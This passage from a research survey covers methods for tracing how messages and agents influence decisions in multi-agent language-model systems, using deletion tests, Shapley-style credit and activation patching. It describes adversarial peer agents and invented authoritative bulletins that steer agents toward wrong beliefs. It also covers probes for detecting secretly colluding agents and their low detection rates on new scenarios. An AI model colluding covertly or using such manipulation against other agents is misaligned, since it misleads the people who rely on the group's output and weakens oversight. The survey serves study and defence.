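The sham edit shows whether rewriting alone would have changed the output. A separate check confirmed that each deletion removed all the earlier points and kept at least 80% of the unrelated ones.

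The dependent point appeared in 95.8% of outputs in the original condition, 96.0% after the sham edit and 2.1% after deletion. Of the 160 links, 149 met the paper's criteria for confirmation.

The test can detect false links but not missed ones, because it examined only links that the model had proposed. One model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also did all the editing, answering and judging. The test reran only the agent at the end of each link, but to explain a group outcome, the investigator has to let the rest of the discussion continue after the deletion so that later agents can respond to the changed message.

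### Crediting agents for content

The main method in the same paper uses links like these to credit agents without rerunning anything. It starts from the weighted points in the final output that earn marks under a scoring guide. A language model then works backwards through the log and classifies each point as new, preserved from an earlier message, or derived from one or more earlier points. The method attributes each step to the agent that took it.

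The method next finds the supports of each output point, meaning the sets of agents whose steps are enough to produce it. It discards any support that contains a smaller one. Let x_i be 1 if agent i is included and 0 if not, and let f_o(x) be 1 when the included agents contain at least one full support of output point o. This function can be written as a sum of products:

f_o(x) = Σ_T c_T × ∏_{i in T} x_i

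Here T runs over sets of agents and c_T is the coefficient for each set. The credit for agent i, which the paper calls its Semantic Shapley Value, is

SSV_i = Σ_o ω(o) × Σ_{T containing i} c_T / |T|

where ω(o) is the weight of the output point and |T| is the number of agents in T. The members of each set therefore share its term equally.

In the paper's example, A introduces a background fact and B introduces the key evidence. C rewrites B's evidence, D summarises A's and B's material, and E writes the final point from B's evidence. The method finds two possible supports in the log, {B, E} and {B, C, E}, and discards the second because it contains the first. That leaves f = x_B × x_E, so B and E each get half the credit and the others get none. If E had worked only from C's rewrite, the support would have been {B, C, E}, and each of the three would have got a third.

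C's credit therefore depends on whether E used the original or the rewrite, and E may have had both in its context. The formula accounts for whether content was available but not whether its wording convinced anyone, so an agent that made an existing claim persuasive can receive no credit.

The paper compared the method with exact Shapley values on 50 medical questions, using three agents. The error in the table is the total absolute difference from the exact values.

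| Method | Rank correlation | Error | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley value | 1.000 | 0 | 95.9 |
| Semantic Shapley Value | 0.814 | 6.61 | 13.7 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.575 | 15.08 | 54.8 |
| A model judging contributions directly | 0.479 | 12.90 | 13.7 |

The method used 85.7% fewer calls than the exact calculation. But the three agents worked separately on different parts of each question, so none influenced another. The result is good evidence that the method can divide credit for a combined answer, but weak evidence that it can explain a debate.

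A second experiment used 200 cases from four workflows in which agents did build on one another's work. These cases had no exact credit values, so the paper compared each agent's credit with how far the score fell after the researchers corrupted that agent's output. The average rank correlation was 0.61 for weak corruption and 0.87 for medium and strong corruption. Some agents contributed little content, but corrupting their output could still ruin the result because of their position in the workflow.

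The credits were also fairly stable when a different model read the log. Agent rankings from four replacement models correlated with the original rankings at 0.82 to 0.96. The links were much less stable. For three of the four models, the overlap with the original links was only 6–10%, partly because some models split reasoning more finely than others. An investigator needs these links to trace a view, so each important link requires a deletion test.

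### Injecting evidence into a shared record

An investigator can inject a claim at a chosen point and observe how far it moves the group. *Ask WhAI* (Moore, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a debugger for such experiments. GPT-4o agents play medical specialists who see a simulated child, one appointment at a time. The child developed severe obsessive symptoms soon after an infection, and doctors disagree about whether infections can cause this condition.

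The agents read and write a shared medical record, which carries views from one appointment to the next. A laboratory agent holds the test results and releases each one only after a doctor orders a test that would reveal it. The debugger pauses the run at a breakpoint after each appointment and asks an agent what it believes. The question and answer stay out of the dialogue, so they do not influence later appointments.

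In one experiment, Moore and colleagues gave the agents an invented bulletin stating that the American Academy of Pediatrics had made such infection-triggered syndromes a research focus. Without the bulletin, the paediatrician was still sceptical at the tenth appointment and neutral at the fifteenth. With it, the paediatrician was neutral by the third appointment and believed in the infection theory by the fifteenth. The neurologist's view did not change.

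The bulletin was the only planned difference, so it probably caused the paediatrician's shift. But all the agents read the file containing the bulletin, so the paediatrician may have responded partly to colleagues it had already influenced. The experiment therefore points to the bulletin as the cause but doesn't show which agent conveyed it.

Another experiment ran the same 16 appointments in six different orders, three times each. The paediatrician's belief rose most when the rheumatologist came early, and stayed low when the rheumatologist was absent. This difference could come from the rheumatologist's opinion or from the test results available. A result enters the record only after somebody requests the test, so changing the order of the doctors can also change the evidence that later doctors see. The debugger can place the same results in the record in every run, which would help separate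 the two effects.

### Calculating a belief from stored arguments

Moore and colleagues can only infer an argument's effect by comparing runs, because each agent's belief forms inside the language model. Yang and colleagues' Belief Engine instead calculates the belief outside the model. It extracts the arguments from each message, marks them as for or against, scores their strength from 0 to 1 and stores them with their source. It then uses a fixed formula to turn the stored arguments into a belief and instructs the language model to write in line with it.

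In the version that starts from a given belief, the formula is

L = L₀ + Σ_i d_i × ln(1 + u × s_i)

L is the log-odds of the claim, ln(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p, and L₀ is its starting value. For argument i, d_i is +1 if it supports the claim and −1 if it opposes it, and s_i is its strength. The uptake u sets how strongly the agent responds to new arguments. Converting L back to a probability gives p = 1/(1 + e^(−L)).

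Suppose C starts at 0.3, so L₀ = −0.847, and has an uptake of 1. It receives three arguments, with invented strengths.

| Argument | Source | Strength | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory report supports the claim | A | 0.9 | +0.642 |
| An expert supports the claim | A | 0.8 | +0.588 |
| An earlier test contradicted it | B | 0.3 | −0.262 |

The total is 0.120, which corresponds to a probability of 0.53, so C now narrowly favours the claim. Without the laboratory report, the total would be −0.522 and the probability 0.37. The report therefore raises C's probability by 0.16 and moves C from opposing the claim to favouring it. Removing only the expert's opinion would lower the probability to 0.39, so C would also oppose the claim in that case.

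Now suppose B repeats the report less convincingly, with a strength of 0.7. The system keeps only the stronger of two near-duplicates, so C's belief stays at 0.53. Otherwise, B's repetition would count as new evidence and raise C's belief to 0.66. If the investigator deletes only A's version and replays the messages, B's version takes its place and C's belief falls only to 0.50, which makes the report look almost irrelevant. If the investigator deletes both versions, C's belief falls to 0.37.

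The software has to recalculate the belief after a deletion. An earlier version marked a replaced argument as archived but did not subtract its effect on the belief.

The attribution is exact because the formula determines the belief. For the same reason, it doesn't show how an ordinary language model would respond to the same arguments. The result also depends on the strength scores. Scores from a language model correlated at only 0.09 with people's ratings of argument quality, compared with 0.72 for a classifier trained on such ratings. In a live discussion, a change in C's belief would also change its replies, and therefore the arguments it received next.

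Yang and colleagues also applied the rule to 2,495 people who had discussed controversial topics online, using the arguments each person had received. Of the 1,116 whose opinion changed, 542 moved in the direction of the extracted arguments and 400 moved against them. For the other 174, the arguments were weak or mixed. With a single set of parameters fitted to everyone, the rule predicted final opinions only slightly better than assuming no change, with a typical error of 0.466 compared with 0.489 on a scale from −1 to 1. The arguments people read evidently leave out much of what changes their opinions, and the same could be true of agents.

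### What is said, how and by whom

*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin et al., April 2026) tests some of these other influences. In its experiments, one agent reads a question and the answers of five peers, each with a reason, and then makes the final decision. Some of the peers are adversaries instructed to argue for a particular wrong answer. The agent sees the peers in random order, identified only by number.

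The researchers changed one feature at a time. To test conformity, they varied the number of adversaries from none to five. To test perceived expertise, they ran the adversaries on stronger or weaker models without telling the deciding agent. For the dominant-speaker effect, they lengthened one adversary's reason from a sentence to three paragraphs. For rhetoric, they told three adversaries to stress their credibility or logic, or to appeal to the reader's emotions.

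The table shows some results with Qwen2.5-14B as the deciding agent. MMLU-Pro is the set of hard exam questions mentioned earlier, and BBQ is the test of social bias.

| Change | Questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| From no adversaries to two | MMLU-Pro, science and maths | 42.5% | 40.8% |
| From two adversaries to three | MMLU-Pro, science and maths | 40.8% | 26.5% |
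| From three adversaries to five | MMLU-Pro, science and maths | 26.5% | 8.3% |
| Three adversaries run on a 14B model instead of a 7B one | MMLU-Pro, all subjects | 37.4% | 31.3% |
| One adversary writes three paragraphs instead of a sentence | BBQ gender questions with the answer in the text | 81.4% | 71.9% |
| One adversary writes three paragraphs instead of a sentence | MMLU-Pro, science and maths | 42.8% | 42.5% |

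The number of adversaries mattered most, especially once they were a majority. Length mattered on some questions but hardly at all on others. Rhetoric lowered this model's accuracy by up to 7 points on ambiguous BBQ questions, whose text does not settle the answer, but had no effect on questions whose text does. Rhetoric also did not make the adversaries more effective against the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. These models are older, but the accuracy of o4-mini, a reasoning model, also fell from 97.5% to 21.5% on ambiguous gender questions when all five peers were adversaries.

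Ko and colleagues keep the wrong answer the same across conditions, so the answer itself cannot explain the differences in results. But the adversaries write new text in each condition. Three paragraphs can contain more arguments than one sentence, and a stronger model may argue better. Three adversaries also give three different reasons, so adding speakers may matter partly because it adds arguments. Because the peers are anonymous, the experiments do not test whether the same words have more influence when a particular speaker says them.

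An investigator could separate these by first fixing the list of claims. To test length or style, an editor would rewrite a message without changing its claims, and someone would check the rewrite in the same way as in the deletion test. To test the effect of the speaker, the investigator would show the same message under different names. To test the effect of the number of speakers, the investigator would compare the result when several agents repeat an argument with the result when one agent makes it once.

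### Independent rediscovery

Agents that run the same model may reach the same point independently, which log analysis can mistake for copying.

The investigator can check this by rerunning the later agent with the task but without any version of the claim. The deletion tests described earlier included 40 points that an agent had apparently preserved from an earlier message, and none reappeared after deletion. A companion test kept the task but removed everything other agents had contributed, and 154 of the 159 points that the log analysis had classified as new reappeared. The analysis therefore distinguished preserved points from new ones well in those workflows, where the agents had different roles. Rediscovery is probably more common in debates, where every agent answers the same question.

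If the claim reappears, the later agent could have reached it alone, but it may still have copied it in the original run. To test for copying, the investigator might change a detail in A's message, such as the date of the laboratory report from 12 March to 14 March, and run the discussion again. If C then writes 14 March, C almost certainly got the detail from A's message, directly or through B. This shows where C got the report, but not that the report changed C's belief.

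### Views that no message introduced

Some views are already in the model. After the first appointment, Moore and colleagues' specialist agents had read the same record but disagreed about whether an infection was a plausible cause. The neurologist objected that streptococcal infections are too common to indicate causation, while the psychiatrist saw severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. Their role prompts had elicited different assumptions from the same training.

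The agents also all assumed that the theory applied only if the child had a current streptococcal infection. Moore and colleagues point out that other conditions can follow an infection that has already passed. A search for the first appearance of this assumption would find whichever agent happened to mention it first, but deleting that agent's sentence would probably change little because the others already assumed it.

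A view can also be present before an agent states it. At the second appointment, the paediatrician called itself sceptical when asked to choose a position on the infection theory. In another run, where the only change was that it was asked for a list of likely diagnoses, it named an infection-related syndrome. A later message might therefore change what the agent reports without giving it a new idea.

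The investigator should question every agent alone before the discussion, in more than one format, and with and without its role prompt. If all the agents already hold the view being traced, it comes from their shared model or instructions, and stopping the agent that voiced it first is unlikely to help. This shared source can also make fitted influence weights wrong.

In such cases, injecting contrary evidence may be more informative than deleting messages. Moore and colleagues found that most attempts to override the specialists' assumptions had little effect. Beliefs shifted only after Moore and colleagues inserted an invented article, attributed to the American Academy of Pediatrics, stating that infections can trigger these symptoms. They suggest that the agents responded to the source's authority as well as the content, but they do not report testing the same article with a less authoritative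 source.

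## Following a message into the receiving model

Deleting a message and rerunning the receiver can show that the message changed the answer, but not how the model processed it. An investigator who can read the receiver's activations can look for the internal steps that led from A's message to C's new answer. The methods come from mechanistic interpretability, which explains a model's output by the internal computations that produced it. Most work in this field studies a single model reading a single prompt, and researchers have only recently applied it to messages between agents.

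### Circuits

A circuit is a small part of a model that accounts for one behaviour. It may consist of attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and MLPs, which process each token position separately. Each component adds its output to a running total at each position, called the residual stream, which later layers read.

The standard example comes from OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 small. Given "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Anna". Earlier researchers traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, as Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. Some heads detect that one name occurs twice, others keep the model from repeating it, and "name mover" heads output the remaining name.

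Researchers usually find circuits by activation replacement, also known as activation patching. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes the usual procedure. The researcher first runs the model on a clean input and stores its activations, then runs it on a corrupted input, such as the same sentence with different names. The researcher then runs the corrupted input again, replacing some activations with the stored ones. If the original answer returns, the stored activations used as replacements carry information that the answer depends on.

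The result depends on the experimenter's choices. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) lists these choices as the two inputs, the kind of corruption, the size of the replaced part and the measure of behaviour.

### Attribution graphs

Testing activations one at a time takes many runs. An attribution graph instead estimates all the links behind one next-token prediction at once. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) present *circuit-tracer*, free software that builds these graphs in three stages.

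The first stage makes the activations easier to interpret. A single neuron often responds to many unrelated concepts, so the method uses an additional small network, a transcoder, to approximate each MLP:

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

h′ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is the MLP's input and h′ is an approximation of the MLP's output. W_enc, W_dec, b_enc and b_dec are learned parameters, and f prevents negative values. The list z is much longer than h, but most of its entries, called features, are zero. Training pushes each feature towards a single meaning, which researchers infer from the texts that activate the feature most strongly.

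In the second stage, the software fixes the attention patterns and scaling factors at the values they had in the run. The input to each feature is then a linear function of the earlier features and input tokens, so the software can calculate each one's direct contribution exactly. These contributions become the graph's edges. Error nodes represent the part of the MLP outputs that the transcoders did not reproduce.

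In the third stage, a researcher removes weak nodes and edges from the graph and tests the rest. The researcher sets a feature to zero or another value, runs the model, and checks whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

An investigator could use such a graph to trace C's answer back to particular words in A's message. But the graph takes the attention pattern as given, so it doesn't explain why C attended to A's message more than to B's. Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that these graphs often miss features relevant to attention. The number of active features also grows with input length, which is a problem for an agent with a long conversation in its context.

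### From sender to receiver

When agents exchange only text, A's activations can affect C only through the tokens that A sends, which are in the log. An investigator can therefore study the computation in A that produced the message separately from the computation in C that turned it into an answer.

*Towards Ethical Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models* (Lee, Lauscher and Albrecht, 2025) proposes a research agenda for tracing such paths. It distinguishes toxic agreement, where agents copy and amplify harmful content, from groupthink, where pressure to conform suppresses dissent. For each, researchers would identify the responsible features, attention heads and neurons, and record them on a "mechanism card". The card would also contain the causal evidence, a diagram of how information passes between agents, testable predictions, recommended interventions and the results of validating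 them.

In the paper's hypothetical example, two agents discuss whether to exclude a group from a forum, and an attention head in one agent copies the other's last harmful token. Weakening the corresponding direction in the activations would prevent the harmful decision. The paper reports no experiments.

### Three runs of the same receiver

The Social Circuits framework, which Meng and colleagues published in September 2026, carries out part of this agenda for the receiver. It adds a third run to the comparison of the receiver with and without a message, and uses the same random seed throughout:

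- **Original-message run:** the receiver reads the message, and the researchers record its answer scores and selected activations.
- **Reference run:** the receiver reads the same input with the message deleted or its tokens shuffled.
- **Activation-replacement run:** the receiver reads the reference input again, but the selected activations come from the original-message run.

The selected activations belong to tokens that follow the message. These tokens are the same in all three runs, so any change in their activations comes from the change to the message.

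The score F(o) of an answer o is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities. For two answers a and b, the message effect is the change in F(a) − F(b) between the reference run and the original-message run. The replacement effect is the corresponding change between the reference run and the replacement run. The recovery ratio ρ is the average replacement effect divided by the average message effect.

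Suppose agent C reads A's message about the false claim, with a meaning "true" and b meaning "false". The scores below are invented.

| Run | Score of a | Score of b | a minus b | C's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With A's message | −0.4 | −1.2 | +0.8 | a |
| Without A's message | −1.1 | −0.5 | −0.6 | b |
| Without the message, with replaced activations | −0.5 | −1.1 | +0.6 | a |

The message moves the difference by 1.4 and replacing the activations moves it by 1.2, so recovery is 1.2/1.4, or 0.86. If a and b are the only possible answers, C's probability for the false claim is 0.35 without the message, 0.69 with it, and 0.65 with the replaced activations.

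Meng and colleagues prove that such an imperfect recovery still gives the same answer if the recovery error is smaller than the gap. The recovery error is the largest discrepancy, over all pairs of answers, between the score differences in the original-message and replacement runs. Here it is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The gap is the chosen answer's lead over its closest competitor in the original-message run. Here it is 0.8, so the error is too small to change the answer. If the message's effect on the score difference between two answers is larger than the error, as 1.4 is here, the replacement also shifts that difference in the same direction.

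The theorem explains why the scores need not match exactly. It is less useful for checking a particular case, because calculating the error requires the replacement run, which already shows whether the answer is the same.

Average recovery can be 1 even when no answer is preserved. Meng and colleagues give an example with two tasks, where each entry is the score of a minus the score of b.

| | Reference | Original message | Replacement |
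|---|---|---|---|
| First task | −2 | −1 | +1 |
| Second task | −2 | +1 | −1 |

The message effects are 1 and 3, and the replacement effects are 3 and 1. Both average 2, so ρ is 1, but the replacement run gives a different answer from the original-message run on both tasks. An investigator therefore needs to report both the average recovery and how often the answers match.

### How often replacement reproduced the answer

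The main test used 240 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA (2Wiki), each of which requires combining facts from several passages. The receiver chose between two supplied answers. As a control, the researchers also inserted the activation change caused by a different message about the same question, rescaled to the size of the original message's change.

| Result on 2Wiki | Gemma-3-4B, same message | Gemma-3-4B, other message | Qwen3-4B, same message | Qwen3-4B, other message |
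|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in the effect on the correct answer's score | 0.187 | 1.280 | 0.121 | 1.039 |
| Same answer as with the message, all cases | 99.61% | 88.89% | 99.78% | 94.23% |
| Same answer, cases where the message changed the answer | 97.81% | 41.07% | 96.73% | 55.06% |

The last row is the most informative, because a replacement that did nothing would still match whenever a message left the answer unchanged, as most messages did. But it rests on fewer cases, since messages changed Qwen3-4B's answer about 7% of the time, or roughly 90 times over three random seeds. The replacement also reproduced harmful effects. Messages lowered Gemma-3-4B's accuracy on average, and replacing the activations lowered it by nearly the same amount.

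The appendix contains much weaker results from Correlated-Trap, a synthetic task in which several agents share a passage supporting a wrong answer and another agent has evidence for the correct answer. Among cases where the message changed the answer, replacement reproduced the new answer in 16.39% for Gemma-3-4B, 1.33% for Qwen3-4B and 4.88% for Qwen3-8B. The average scores still moved in the expected direction for Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-8B, but for Qwen3-4B they did so only when the message reinforced a shared error, not when it corrected one.

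Replacing one layer at a time in Gemma-3-4B recovered the most at layer 15. Replacing some other layers moved the scores in the opposite direction from the way the message moved them.

### Whether high recovery locates a mechanism

The 2Wiki results can be explained more simply by the choice of replaced tokens than by where in the receiver the message had its effect. Meng and colleagues replaced activations at six layers at the last token before the two answers diverge. The model calculates next-token probabilities from that position, so the message's effect on the choice must arrive there. Activations from the later layers probably contain most of the finished choice, whatever computation produced it.

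Meng and colleagues prove an extreme case in which recovery is 100% at any layer and for any message. Suppose the original and reference messages occupy the same token positions. In the reference-message run, an investigator replaces one layer's output with the output from the original-message run, at every message token and every later token used to score the answer. The layer's outputs before the message already match, because no token can read later ones. The layer's whole output is now the same as in the original-message run, and so is everything calculated from it. Recovery therefore gives no information about where the effect arose.

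Similar behaviour appears in single-model experiments. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) used pairs of sentences in which the model had to repeat the first sentence's subject. Replacement worked at the subject's token in early layers and at the final token in late layers. Many different circuits would produce high recovery at the final token.

The control with another message shows that the content of the activation change matters, not just its size. But it does not rule out that the last position already holds a nearly finished choice, because activations from another message would then hold the choice that the other message led to.

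On Correlated-Trap, the replaced tokens came after the message but before the answer, so the receiver could still attend directly to the shuffled message when it began its answer. Recovery of changed answers was far lower than on 2Wiki, as expected if the 2Wiki result depended on replacing a position that the effect had to pass through. The two experiments also used different tasks and reference messages, so the choice of positions may not explain the whole difference.

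To locate a mechanism, an investigator would need to find a small set of activations that recovers much of the effect, and show that comparable sets do not. For C, the investigator could replace only the activations at the tokens of A's sentence about the laboratory report, one layer at a time, and compare the result with that for other sentences of the same length. Meng and colleagues leave the search for a smaller set to future work.

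### Activations that interact

Even a well-chosen set of activations may not have a single contribution, because its effect can depend on the rest of the model. Researchers usually replace activations in one of two directions, either inserting them from the run with the message into the run without it, or the reverse. Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that the two directions measure different quantities.

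The table extends the example of C to both directions. The value of 0.5 is new and also invented.

| Input | Source of the selected activations | Score of a minus score of b |
|---|---|---|
| No message | Run without the message | −0.6 |
| No message | Run with the message | +0.6 |
| Message | Run without the message | +0.5 |
| Message | Run with the message | +0.8 |

Inserting the activations into the run without the message raises the difference by 1.2, or 86% of the message's effect. Taking them out of the run with the message lowers it by only 0.3, or 21%. The first number is called the pure indirect effect and the second the natural indirect effect. They differ by the interaction:

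interaction = 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.5 + (−0.6) = −0.9

A negative interaction can mean other activations carry the same information, so the selected ones are sufficient but hardly necessary. Leave-one-out has the same difficulty with agents that can replace one another. A positive interaction means the selected activations have more effect when the rest of the model has also processed the message. Social Circuits calculates its recovery ratio in the first direction only, so a ratio of 0.86 does not show that blocking those activations would have prevented the error.

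The pure and natural indirect effects of a head can differ greatly. In the GPT-2 circuit for choosing a name, one name mover head has a pure indirect effect of 2.575, the highest of all 144 heads. Its interaction is −2.281, so its natural indirect effect is 0.294, which ranks twelfth.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the interaction:

|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × K

δ_M is how far the two inputs move the selected activations apart, and δ_B is how far they move the information that bypasses them. K is the greatest curvature of the model's later computation over the relevant range, which is zero if that computation is linear. When the two inputs differed by one word, the two directions ranked GPT-2's attention heads almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.996. When all the names in a sentence changed, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2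 medium.

Deleting a whole message changes far more of the input than changing one word does, so interactions inside a receiving agent may well be large. An investigator can reduce them by changing a single claim or date in the message, but small changes can hide relevant components. When researchers swapped the two names in the GPT-2 sentences, the usual ranking placed all four heads of one type outside the top 26, even though one of them had ranked second under the larger change.

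Adding up individual effects is also unreliable. Disabling the 26 heads of the GPT-2 circuit lowered the model's preference for the right name by 4.75, but disabling all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help the model when the circuit works but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is disabled.

### Using activations to choose messages

Meng and colleagues' method, Circuit-Guided Deliberation, also uses activations to decide which messages a receiver should see. The receiver first reads every combination of the available messages. For each combination, the method averages activations over six layers and compresses them into 64 numbers. It then multiplies the change in the receiver's numbers by the corresponding numbers for the senders, and calculates a score from the results and information about the text. The receiver answers using the combination with the highest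 score, or without any messages if no score is above zero.

The researchers train only the scoring formula and leave the language models unchanged. They train it on 340 2Wiki questions for which they recorded whether each combination led to a correct answer.

| Accuracy on 2Wiki with two supplied answers | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 84.17% | 78.75% | 81.67% |
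| Both messages | 85.28% | 83.89% | 82.78% |
| Messages chosen by Circuit-Guided Deliberation | 89.72% | 91.11% | 87.36% |

When the receivers had to write their own answers, choosing messages with Circuit-Guided Deliberation beat the strongest alternative by 11.25 to 30.69 percentage points, depending on the model. Every method had the same limit on generated tokens, based on what Circuit-Guided Deliberation had used. This may have handicapped methods that need longer discussions, since the researchers counted unfinished answers as they stood. The limit also didn't include the computation needed to read each combination of messages. The number of combinations, including the empty one, doubles with each added message, from four for two messages to 1,024 for ten.

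Comparing the method with selectors that use the same messages is a better test of the activations. With written answers, a selector that used only the text was 4.6 points less accurate than the method on Gemma-3-4B and 4.9 points less accurate on Qwen3-8B, so the activations added useful information. Using the change in the receiver's activations instead of its activations before and after made little difference. With two supplied answers and matched settings, using the change gave 3, 8 and 3 more correct answers out of 720 on the three models.

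For attribution, the scores could flag messages likely to mislead a receiver. They do not divide credit for a past outcome, and a message's score can predict an error that the message did not cause.

### Probes across several agents

Another approach reads activations from all the agents at once. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) introduces NARCBench, a benchmark for detecting agents that secretly cooperate. It uses a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations. Training finds a direction d that separates colluding agents from honest ones. Each agent i then gets the score

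s_i = z̄_i · d

where z̄_i is the average of its activations. A second step combines the agents' scores, for example by taking the highest or by measuring how far the top scores stand above the rest. If the combined score exceeds a threshold, the system reports collusion.

*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) reran the code on the released activations of Qwen3-32B. On scenarios like those in training, the probes separated colluding from honest groups perfectly. On different scenarios, the best method for each model had an AUROC (the probability that a colluding group scores higher than an honest one) of 0.79 to 0.85. At a threshold meant to allow 1% false alarms, these methods detected only 17–23% of the colluding groups. These detection rates are uncertain because each part of the benchmark has at most 36 honest cases, and a single false alarm among 36 is already a rate of 2.8%.

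These probes need no reruns, so an investigator could use them to decide whose messages to delete first. A high score shows that an agent's activations resemble those of colluding agents in the training data, but not that the agent's messages changed what the group believed.

### Access and model size

When agents are built on a closed commercial model, an investigator can usually delete messages and rerun the agents, but needs the cooperation of the company that runs the model to do the replacement run. An open model given the same context can stand in for the receiver, but the investigator would then learn about the open model's activations, not the original's.

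The models in these experiments are also small. Meng and colleagues replaced activations in models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters, and Hanna and colleagues' software handles models with up to 14 billion. Larger models may have more redundant components. In Vaidvanathan and colleagues' tests on the GPT-2 family, the two directions of replacement agreed less in the larger models, which suggests that results from small receivers may not hold for larger ones.

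### From one message to many rounds

Replacement tests usually measure how one message affects one answer, but a group error may depend on a combination of messages. In one of Meng and colleagues' examples, a receiver had to calculate a number of bees. One sender forgot to subtract the bees that had returned, and the other left out the later departures. Both messages ended in a wrong answer, but the receiver gave the correct one, 75, after reading both. It answered wrongly with only one message or none, so testing each message alone would have suggested that neither helped.

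Repetition also changes a message's effect. Meng and colleagues sent seven messages supporting a wrong answer to receivers that had started with the right one. The share of receivers that switched was 6.25% when the messages were identical, 73.19% when they were paraphrases, and 95.14% when they contained different evidence from different senders. A paraphrase from B can therefore add greatly to the effect of A's original message even if it contains no new evidence. In a separate test with Gemma-3-4B, the facts and reasoning in a message mattered far more than its conclusion. Accuracy was 89.65% with the original messages, 90.14% with only their facts and reasoning, and 52.22% with only their suggested answers.

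*Not Just RLHF* (2026) studied how several peers together affect a model's internal activity. It replaced activations at ten layers and varied the number of wrong peers from zero to four, with 400 questions in each condition. Whenever the peers lowered the model's accuracy, replacement began to restore the correct answer between layers 14 and 18. Replacement had a large effect only when the peers were nearly unanimous if their answers appeared in the user's role, but an even split was enough if they appeared in the assistant's role.

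The paper concludes that a single circuit is responsible in all these conditions. The shared pattern is consistent with that, but two different circuits could also produce their results at the same depth. A stronger test would be to replace one group of components under one condition and check whether the same replacement works under the others.

Over several rounds, the investigator also has to follow the text between agents. To measure A's influence on C through B, they would run B with and without A's message and give each reply to C. To find the steps inside B, they would replace activations in B, let B write a reply, and give that reply to C.

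In *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues distinguish failures in a single output from failures that develop over several steps, and argue that the second kind needs new methods. In *Accountable Deployment of Agentic AI Demands Layered, System-Level Interpretability*, Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues similarly argue that circuit analysis explains individual outputs but not how failures emerge from interactions over time.

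Additional rounds can lead a group to correct more of its wrong answers but also abandon more of its right ones. In Meng and colleagues' tests with three Gemma-3-4B agents, a third round raised the share of wrong answers corrected from 17.83% to 43.50% and the share of right answers abandoned from 1.50% to 21.50%. Tracing such a change takes many runs. Three agents that read one another for three rounds receive 18 messages in total, so testing each message with one reference run and one replacement run takes 36 runs, without repeating any or testing combinations of messages.

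## Limits in large populations

With thousands of agents, rerunning the system to test each agent or message takes too much compute, and one agent's effect becomes too small to measure. Some outcomes in large populations are also not driven by any single agent or message.

### The cost of rerunning

The number of possible groups doubles with each added agent, so computing exact Shapley values for 100 agents would require the values of about 1.3 × 10³⁰ groups. An investigator can sample random orders in which agents join, but each sampled order still takes N runs for N agents. Leave-one-out takes less computation, but the number of runs and the size of each run both grow with the population. If every agent writes ten messages per run, testing each of 1,000 agents once takes about ten million messages.

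One run per agent would not be enough, either. Suppose the outcome is the share of agents that choose a certain answer, and removing one agent from a population of 1,000 changes that share by 0.1 percentage points. If the agents choose independently, the share varies by about 1.6 points between runs. For the effect to be twice its standard error, the investigator would need about 2,000 runs with the agent and 2,000 without it. In a population of ten, where removing one agent changes the share by 10 points, 20 runs of each kind would be enough. If the whole population instead settles on one of two answers by chance, the share is either 0% or 100% in each run, and detecting the 0.1-point effect takes about two million runs of each kind.

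Removing many random agents in each run would use the runs more efficiently. But removing an agent also changes what its neighbours do, and Ferrarotti and colleagues point out that this interference makes causal inference in networks of agents much harder.

### Fading in every agent at once

*Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) avoids reruns by replacing the system with a formula that calculates the outcome from recorded data about each agent. It then divides the outcome among the agents using the Aumann–Shapley value, the version of the Shapley value for very large populations.

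When agents join a huge population in random order, those present at any moment are a nearly representative sample of the whole population. The method therefore scales all agents up together, from a baseline to their recorded values, instead of adding them one at a time. Along the way, it measures how sensitive the outcome is to each agent.

Let z_i be the recorded value for agent i, such as its number of posts, z⁰ the baseline and f the outcome. At stage τ, which runs from 0 to 1, agent i has the value z⁰ + τ(z_i − z⁰). By the chain rule, the outcome then changes at the rate

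df/dτ = Σ_i (z_i − z⁰) × ∂f/∂z_i

Integrating the left side over τ gives the total change in the outcome. Integrating the right side gives one term for each agent, which is that agent's contribution:

φ_i = (z_i − z⁰) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂z_i dτ

The derivative is taken at stage τ. If each agent has several features, its contribution is the sum of these terms over the features. The contributions add up to the total change by construction, and the paper shows that they also satisfy the other Shapley axioms.

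Variance is a useful example. With a baseline of zero, every value at stage τ is τ times its final size, so the derivative for agent i is 2τ(z_i − z̄)/N, where z̄ is the population mean. The integral of 2τ from 0 to 1 is 1, which leaves

φ_i = z_i(z_i − z̄)/N

A computer needs one pass through the data to find the mean and another to calculate every contribution, so doubling the number of agents only doubles the work. For a smooth outcome without such a simple solution, software can calculate all the derivatives together in about the time it takes to evaluate f once. The paper's default is to do this at 30 values of τ and average the results.

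On an ordinary computer, the path integral divided one outcome among a million agents in about 9 milliseconds, while estimating Shapley values from 1,000 samples took about 15 minutes. Leave-one-out on the same formula was about as fast as the path integral, so most of the time saved comes from replacing the system with a formula. The path integral's advantage over leave-one-out is that its contributions add up to the outcome.

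### Credit for activity or for influence

The formula takes each agent's recorded behaviour as given, so if agent A persuades agent B to post, B gets the credit for those posts.

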